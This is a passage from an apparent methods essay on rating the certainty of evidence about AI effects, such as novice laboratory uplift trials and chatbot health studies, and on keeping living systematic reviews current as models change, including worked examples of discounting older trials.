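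One response is to make a narrower claim. "Mid-2025 models gave these novices no large gain" can reach moderate certainty because the trial tested those models with those novices. But this claim doesn't help an official who has to decide about a model released last week.

Indirect evidence can also support more certainty than direct evidence. When reviewers compared mechanical and tissue heart valves for dialysis patients, the direct evidence on bleeding was of very low certainty. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers turned to five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients. Warfarin roughly tripled bleeding (ratio 2.99, interval 1.46 to 6.13), and after allowing for indirectness, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding. It helped that the effect was large and doctors understood its cause. An AI finding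 might deserve similar treatment if it had appeared with many models and had a well-tested explanation.

Guyatt and colleagues argue that it is better to use evidence of very low certainty than to ignore it, and they criticise panels for saying that no evidence exists when they mean no direct evidence. They also warn against reading too much into such evidence, citing the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 treatment.

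### Rating a calculation

GRADE's guidance on modelled evidence gives another answer. "Model" here means a mathematical model, which can be as simple as multiplying a baseline success rate by a relative effect. For instance, Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the control group, 6.6 per cent completed it, so the estimate implies a gain of about 2 percentage points, and the top of the range implies about 9. If 20 per cent of a later control group succeeded, the top of the same range would imply a gain of 27 points.

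Brozek and colleagues apply all the usual GRADE criteria to the output of such calculations, and they hold that the output can be no more certain than the least certain input that makes a real difference to it. This limit is a useful test for attempts to carry trial results forward with benchmark scores. Those attempts need the old trial's effect, the two models' scores, and a conversion rate between benchmark points and uplift.

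Suppose the old model had no effect and the new one scores 20 points higher on a benchmark. If each benchmark point adds 0.1 percentage points of uplift, the new model's uplift is 2 percentage points. If each adds 0.6, the uplift is 12 percentage points, which is above the threshold. The conclusion depends on this conversion rate, and there is no good estimate of it for laboratory work. Certainty is therefore very low, even if researchers measure the scores precisely.

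The claim that a newer model helps at least as much as an older one deserves a higher certainty rating than a claim about the exact size of the effect, because it only requires that the conversion rate isn't negative.

Brozek and colleagues also distinguish inputs that don't suit the calculation from an output that doesn't suit the decision. A prediction about harmless laboratory tasks could have excellent inputs and still be indirect evidence about weapons. Their approach shows what to study next, although it won't turn a very low rating into a high one. In this example, a trial of several models would help far more than another benchmark.

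### Likelihood and certainty

A claim can have a low certainty rating and still be likely to be true. Someone can think it quite likely that late-2026 models help novices more than mid-2025 ones did, while recognising that a single good trial could change their mind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence in a finding and, where the evidence allows, also gives a likelihood on a separate scale, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent.

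A statement about AI could include both a probability and a certainty rating: "Late-2026 models without safeguards probably help novices in the laboratory at least as much as mid-2025 models did (about 85 per cent likely; low certainty)." The 85 per cent is invented, but a real review could get such a number from a panel of forecasters. The review should give the number's source, because forecasters can be badly wrong, as they were about how many people with AI would finish the Active Site tasks.

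Firm action can be justified even when certainty is low. GRADE's guidance allows strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence in a few situations, such as when a patient's life is in danger and a treatment looks promising. Similarly, a company could justify strict safeguards without being sure that its model is dangerous, if the possible harm is severe and the safeguards place little burden on legitimate users.

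### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

The biological section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes the evidence in ordinary words instead of graded levels. It calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and says there is "substantial uncertainty" about how far AI raises the risk. It cites one recent study in which AI gave substantial help and earlier studies that found little or no effect. The earlier studies, it says, had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and "have quickly become outdated" as models improved.

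Under GRADE, small samples are a matter of imprecision, while unrepresentative participants and outdated models are forms of indirectness. The distinction matters because the criticism about sample size applies just as much to the positive study, Anthropic's written planning exercise for Claude Opus 4, which had only eight to ten people in each group. Only the point about outdated models counts mainly against the null results, for the reasons given above. Bengio and colleagues do say later in the section that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer findings.

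They also report that several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. In GRADE's terms, certainty in the claim "this model gives novices no meaningful help" was too low for the developers to rely on it. Readers can easily misread this as meaning that the models probably do help, but certainty in that claim could also be low.

The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the Active Site result, which came out in the same month as the review. It mentions an unfinished study of novices part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This was probably the Active Site trial, which the forum also helped fund. Adding the result would make the evidence look even more mixed, but that could be because trials of similar models disagree or because newer models help more than older ones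 did. These possibilities call for different responses, and rating the evidence separately for each generation of models would help to show which is more likely.

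## Keeping reviews up to date as models change

A certainty rating for a claim about current models holds only as of the date of the rating. It could fall with the next model release or rise with the next trial, and readers of a review that is never updated would not learn of either change.

Ordinary medical reviews also go out of date, but more slowly. Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews and sets standards for them, has a handbook chapter called *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024). The chapter cites a study of 100 reviews, half of which needed an update within about five and a half years. Within two years, 23 per cent were out of date, including 7 per cent that were out of date on the day they were published.

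### How a living review works

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed living systematic reviews in *PLoS Medicine* in 2014, and in 2017 he and others described the method in four papers in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. The practical rules here come from guidance by Cochrane (2019), which tested the approach on five of its own reviews.

A living review begins as an ordinary one. The team publishes a protocol with the question, the search terms and the rules for which studies to include, and then publishes a baseline review. After that, it repeats the search every month in the main databases and trial registries and applies the same inclusion rules to any new studies. Without fixed rules, a team that already knows a trial's result could find a reason to leave it out.

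A team can search for new studies every month without rewriting the review each time. If a search finds nothing, the team only changes the date of the last search. If it finds a study that is unlikely to alter the conclusions, the team tells readers that the study is waiting to be added. If a study is likely to alter them, the team announces that an update is coming, redoes the analysis and publishes a new version with its own identifier, so people can tell which version a decision relied on.

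Review teams should state in the protocol what would trigger an update, such as a change in the direction of the effect or in the GRADE rating. Nobody has established how large a numerical change should trigger one. Teams that expect many new studies can update on a fixed schedule instead, for example every four months.

*Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking. Across 30 search updates, the team needed to update the review only three times.

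The protocol also needs a rule for when to stop updating the review. Cochrane suggests stopping when the question no longer matters to decision-makers, the evidence is reasonably certain, or no more relevant research is expected. Under the protocol for *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, a living review of a class of drugs, the team looks at new evidence every three months. If an update leads to a meeting to weigh all the evidence, the team also considers whether it has answered its questions and can stop.

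### Two rules that don't suit AI

Cochrane notes that a review question may no longer matter, for example because the treatment has been superseded. GPT-4o had been superseded before either the Kenyan or the British health trial was published, so a living review of that model would already have lost its relevance. The question therefore has to cover a class of product, such as "general-purpose chatbots available to the public in the year before the search".

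A bigger problem is that Cochrane's scheme treats a review's conclusions as up to date if the search finds no new studies. That is sensible for a drug, because the drug hasn't changed since last month. But a conclusion about current chatbots can lose support in a month when nobody publishes a study, because a company has released a new chatbot.

A living review of AI therefore needs at least one trigger for updates that doesn't depend on new studies. The team could commit to re-rating its conclusions every six months, or whenever the best public model scores a stated number of points above the best model tested in any trial. Even if the trials and results hadn't changed, the rating for "mid-2025 models gave these novices no large gain" would stay the same, but the rating for the same claim about current models might drop.

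### Chatbots in the care of older people

The first living review of chatbots for older patients shows how a review can go out of date when a team checks its triggers too rarely. For *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* (2026), Johnson, Duin and colleagues searched five databases up to 1 May 2025 and published their baseline review on 13 March 2026. From 2,065 records, they included nine studies, each with 8 to 28 participants. Six studies used a version of GPT-3.5, one used GPT-4, and one didn't give a version. The last named "ChatGPT 3.0", which is probably a slip, since ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5. Most of the studies measured whether people found the chatbot usable or acceptable, and none tested its clinical effectiveness in a trial.

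The team plans its next update "two years from now". OpenAI released GPT-5 between the baseline review's search and its publication, and made GPT-5.6 public on 9 July 2026, less than four months after the review was published. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter issue, covers the GPT-5.6 release along with new models from SpaceXAI and Meta.

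Suppose a trial came out in June 2025, just after the first search. If the two years run from the baseline review's publication, the team will find the trial in March 2028. If the update then takes ten months to publish, as the baseline did, the trial will enter the review in early 2029. Bin Tareaf and colleagues roughly estimate that the models in medical trials are already about 21 months old when the trials are published, so the model this trial tested would be more than five years old by then.

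Johnson and colleagues chose a two-year schedule so that new evidence would have time to move beyond pilot studies. That is a fair reason not to rewrite the review every month, but it doesn't justify stopping the search between updates. The e-cigarette team, whose review they cite for their schedule, searched monthly.

The plan has four triggers for a major revision:

- New evidence fundamentally alters the conclusions.
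- The new studies sufficiently outnumber the old ones.
- New methods appear, such as a tool for judging the quality of chatbot studies.
- The people who use the review report that the evidence no longer meets their needs, for example because trials in ordinary care now exist.

These four are mostly sensible, but none is a change in the chatbots themselves. The team will also check them only at each two-year search, so a decisive trial published in the month after a search could go unassessed for almost two years.

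The label "living" gives readers very little assurance that this review will be kept up to date. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* (Khamis, Kahale and colleagues, 2019) treats a review as living if its authors call it that, until they withdraw the label or publish no update for three times the planned interval. By that definition, this review could go without an update until 2032 and still count as living.

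### One name, several models

Even a team that searches every month has to know which model each study tested. This was the subject of a 2026 exchange in the journal *JMIR AI* about a review of language models in mental health care by Leung, Johnson and McRae. The review covered studies up to March 2026 and pooled four studies under the name GPT-4 and four under GPT-3.5.

In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected that the name "GPT-4" covered several versions of the model. OpenAI released the first in March 2023 and further dated versions in June and November. On a test of identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84 per cent with the March version to 51 per cent with the June version. Zhang concluded that the pooled estimate for GPT-4 "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy".

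A test on prime numbers is very different from screening for depression, so the size of that fall is a poor guide to how much the mental-health results could have changed. But the general problem affects more than one company's models and more than one test. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports different performance for versions of Claude 3.5 released a few months apart in 2024.

Zhang also objected that the review's abstract reported higher pooled sensitivity for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 without mentioning that nobody had formally tested the difference. (Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies.)

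Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) replied for the review team in *Authors' Reply*. They conceded that a pooled estimate is an average over several closely related models and shouldn't be read as the performance of one. They also agreed that the comparison was descriptive and didn't show GPT-4 to be superior. They corrected Zhang's statement that the review didn't extract testing dates. An appendix to the review has a date field for every study and exact version identifiers for several. Where a study gave no date, the team recorded it as missing instead of guessing.

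They did not take up Zhang's suggestion to repeat the analysis without the studies that omitted the model version. With four studies per model, excluding those studies might have left too few to pool. They noted that results varied widely between studies, and that prompts, patients, tasks and definitions of the outcome could all have contributed. Nobody can calculate how much of the variation came from the model versions.

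Zhang's most practical suggestion was to use publication dates to narrow down which model a study used. A study published in September 2023 can't have used the November version of GPT-4. This works well for quick studies of a new model, but much less well for trials. A trial published in 2026 that names only "ChatGPT" could have used almost any version released since 2022.

Both sides want primary studies to report the exact model version and the date of testing, which VERSIO-AI also requests. Johnson, Leung and Chan add that better reporting won't be enough unless reviews also become faster, and they suggest using AI to help screen studies.

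### Updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report now comes out more often, with short reports between its main editions. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full one to January 2025. The report's writers later argued that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) recounts.

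Key Updates keep the International AI Safety Report current between full editions. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025 (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed six weeks later, on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The second full edition came out in February 2026.

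This is much faster than a review every two years, and policymakers can read a short update on one subject more easily than a 220-page report. But experts write each Key Update about selected developments, whereas a living review repeats the same search for the same question. If an update doesn't mention novices and biology, readers can't tell whether the experts searched for new trials and found none or didn't search.

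The Active Site laboratory trial came out too late for the 2026 edition, and there doesn't appear to have been a Key Update since. With a monthly search and a status note, readers of the biology section could have learned about the trial within weeks, even if the full analysis had to wait for the next edition.

### Exclude, group or discount older trials

When a new trial arrives, the review team has to decide how to treat the old ones, and for AI this decision affects most of the evidence. Cochrane tells teams to decide in the protocol how they will treat "legacy" information, such as results for a treatment that is no longer licensed.

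Suppose two trials measured how AI affects the time people need for a task. The log effect was 0.17 (standard error 0.08) in the old trial and -0.04 (standard error 0.06) in the new one. This means that tasks took about 19 per cent longer with AI in the old trial and 4 per cent less time in the new one. These figures are close to METR's results for its first developer trial and for the newly recruited developers in its second.

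**Excluding the old trial** leaves -0.04 as the answer. This is simple, and it is right if the old product has nothing in common with the new one. But the same rule would have removed almost everything from the review of chatbots for older people. It also discards findings that may still hold after the model is replaced, such as how users behave.

**Grouping trials by model generation** lets the team keep both results and report them separately, so readers can see that the estimates differ. The team can also rate its certainty in each estimate. It has to set the boundaries by release date, benchmark score or type of product before it sees the results. It also has to know which version each trial used, which the mental-health review often could not determine. Each group may also be very small.

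**Keeping the old trial but giving it less weight** produces a single estimate for current models that still draws on older evidence. One method is the power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described in 2000. In Bayesian statistics, researchers start with a prior, which is what they believed before seeing the new data, and use those data to update it. With a power prior, the prior comes from the old trial, but the team first raises that trial's likelihood (how well each possible effect fits its data) to a power between 0 and 1. The old trial counts in full at a power of 1 and not at all at 0.

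For estimates like these, the calculation is a weighted average. A trial's normal weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which is about 156 for the old trial and 278 for the new one. The power prior multiplies the old trial's weight by the chosen factor. At full weight, the pooled effect is:

(156 × 0.17 − 278 × 0.04) / (156 + 278) ≈ +0.04

At a quarter of its weight, the old trial counts for 39 instead of 156:

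(39 × 0.17 − 278 × 0.04) / (39 + 278) ≈ −0.01

This is the same as pretending that the old trial had a quarter as many participants.

| Factor for the old trial | Pooled log effect | Change in task time with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | -0.04 | -4% (-15% to +8%) |
| 0.25 | -0.01 | -1% (-12% to +10%) |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | +1% (-9% to +12%) |
| 1 (full weight) | +0.04 | +4% (-6% to +14%) |

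The estimate changes sign at a factor of about 0.42. Every interval includes zero, so a careful reader would draw much the same conclusion from each row. But someone writing a press release about these two trials could claim that AI speeds people up by citing the second row, or that it slows them down by citing the last.

So someone has to justify the factor, and saying that 0.25 seemed reasonable is a weak justification. Reviewers can instead estimate the factor from the data, giving the old trial less weight the more it disagrees with the new one. But with only one trial of each kind, the data provide very little information about the right factor.

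It is more useful to argue about how much the true effect usually changes from one generation of models to the next than about how much to discount an old trial. Cutting the old trial to a quarter of its weight doubles its standard error, from 0.08 to 0.16. Adding a typical change of about 0.14 on the log scale, or roughly 15 per cent, has the same result, because 0.08² + 0.14² ≈ 0.16². The pooled estimate turns negative once the typical change exceeds about 10 per cent. Nobody can observe a "correct" discount, but repeated trials and trials of several models could provide evidence about the typical change. There are too few such trials so far to give a firm answer.

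The power prior also can't correct for an old trial being wrong in a particular direction, whatever factor is chosen. It only treats the trial as less informative. If everybody agrees that newer tools save more time, the old result probably errs towards a slowdown. Discounting it reduces the error, but any weight above zero still biases the estimate towards a slowdown.

For most reviews of AI, grouping trials by model generation seems the best default because it hides the least information. A discounted estimate is a useful supplement if the team chose a range of discount factors before seeing the new trial and shows the result across that range, as in the table. Excluding an older trial makes most sense when its product worked so differently that the team wouldn't have included it in the review question.

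### Reviews with no trials to add

A living review can't make up for a lack of trials. Monthly searches up to May 2025 would have found the same nine studies of older people, none of which was a trial of effectiveness. Cochrane recommends living reviews only where new evidence that could change the conclusions is likely to emerge. For many uses of AI, decision-makers badly want an answer and the evidence is very uncertain, but no suitable trial is under way.

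Faster updating can also make a review worse. Small studies and preprints usually appear sooner than large trials, so a team that updates quickly will often add the weaker evidence first. If the trigger is the number of new studies, as in the older-people review, a dozen more pilots could lead to a major revision. The earliest results may also be unusual. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, warn of bias when researchers publish striking results first and a review is done at that point.

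Repeating an analysis as data accumulate raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose AI has no effect, and a team tests for one at the usual 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches of data. The chance that at least one test will appear to show an effect is about 14 per cent. Statistical methods can correct for this, but Cumpston and Flemyng report that Cochrane discourages them for ordinary updates and allows them only for a series of studies planned together from the start.

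Seidler and colleagues recommend planning studies together. In a prospective meta-analysis, reviewers find trials that are planned or under way, and agree with the teams on outcomes and analysis before anyone knows the results. One such collaboration combined separately funded trials of oxygen levels for premature babies, because a single trial large enough to settle the question wasn't feasible. In a version called ALL-IN, teams share their participants' data continuously so reviewers can keep the combined analysis up to date.

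This could suit AI trials well, because teams working at the same time can test the same models. If four laboratories each ran a trial of Active Site's size in the same summer, together they could nearly reach the number of participants needed to detect a doubling of the success rate. If each trial cost as much as the original, the total would be about $7.6 million.
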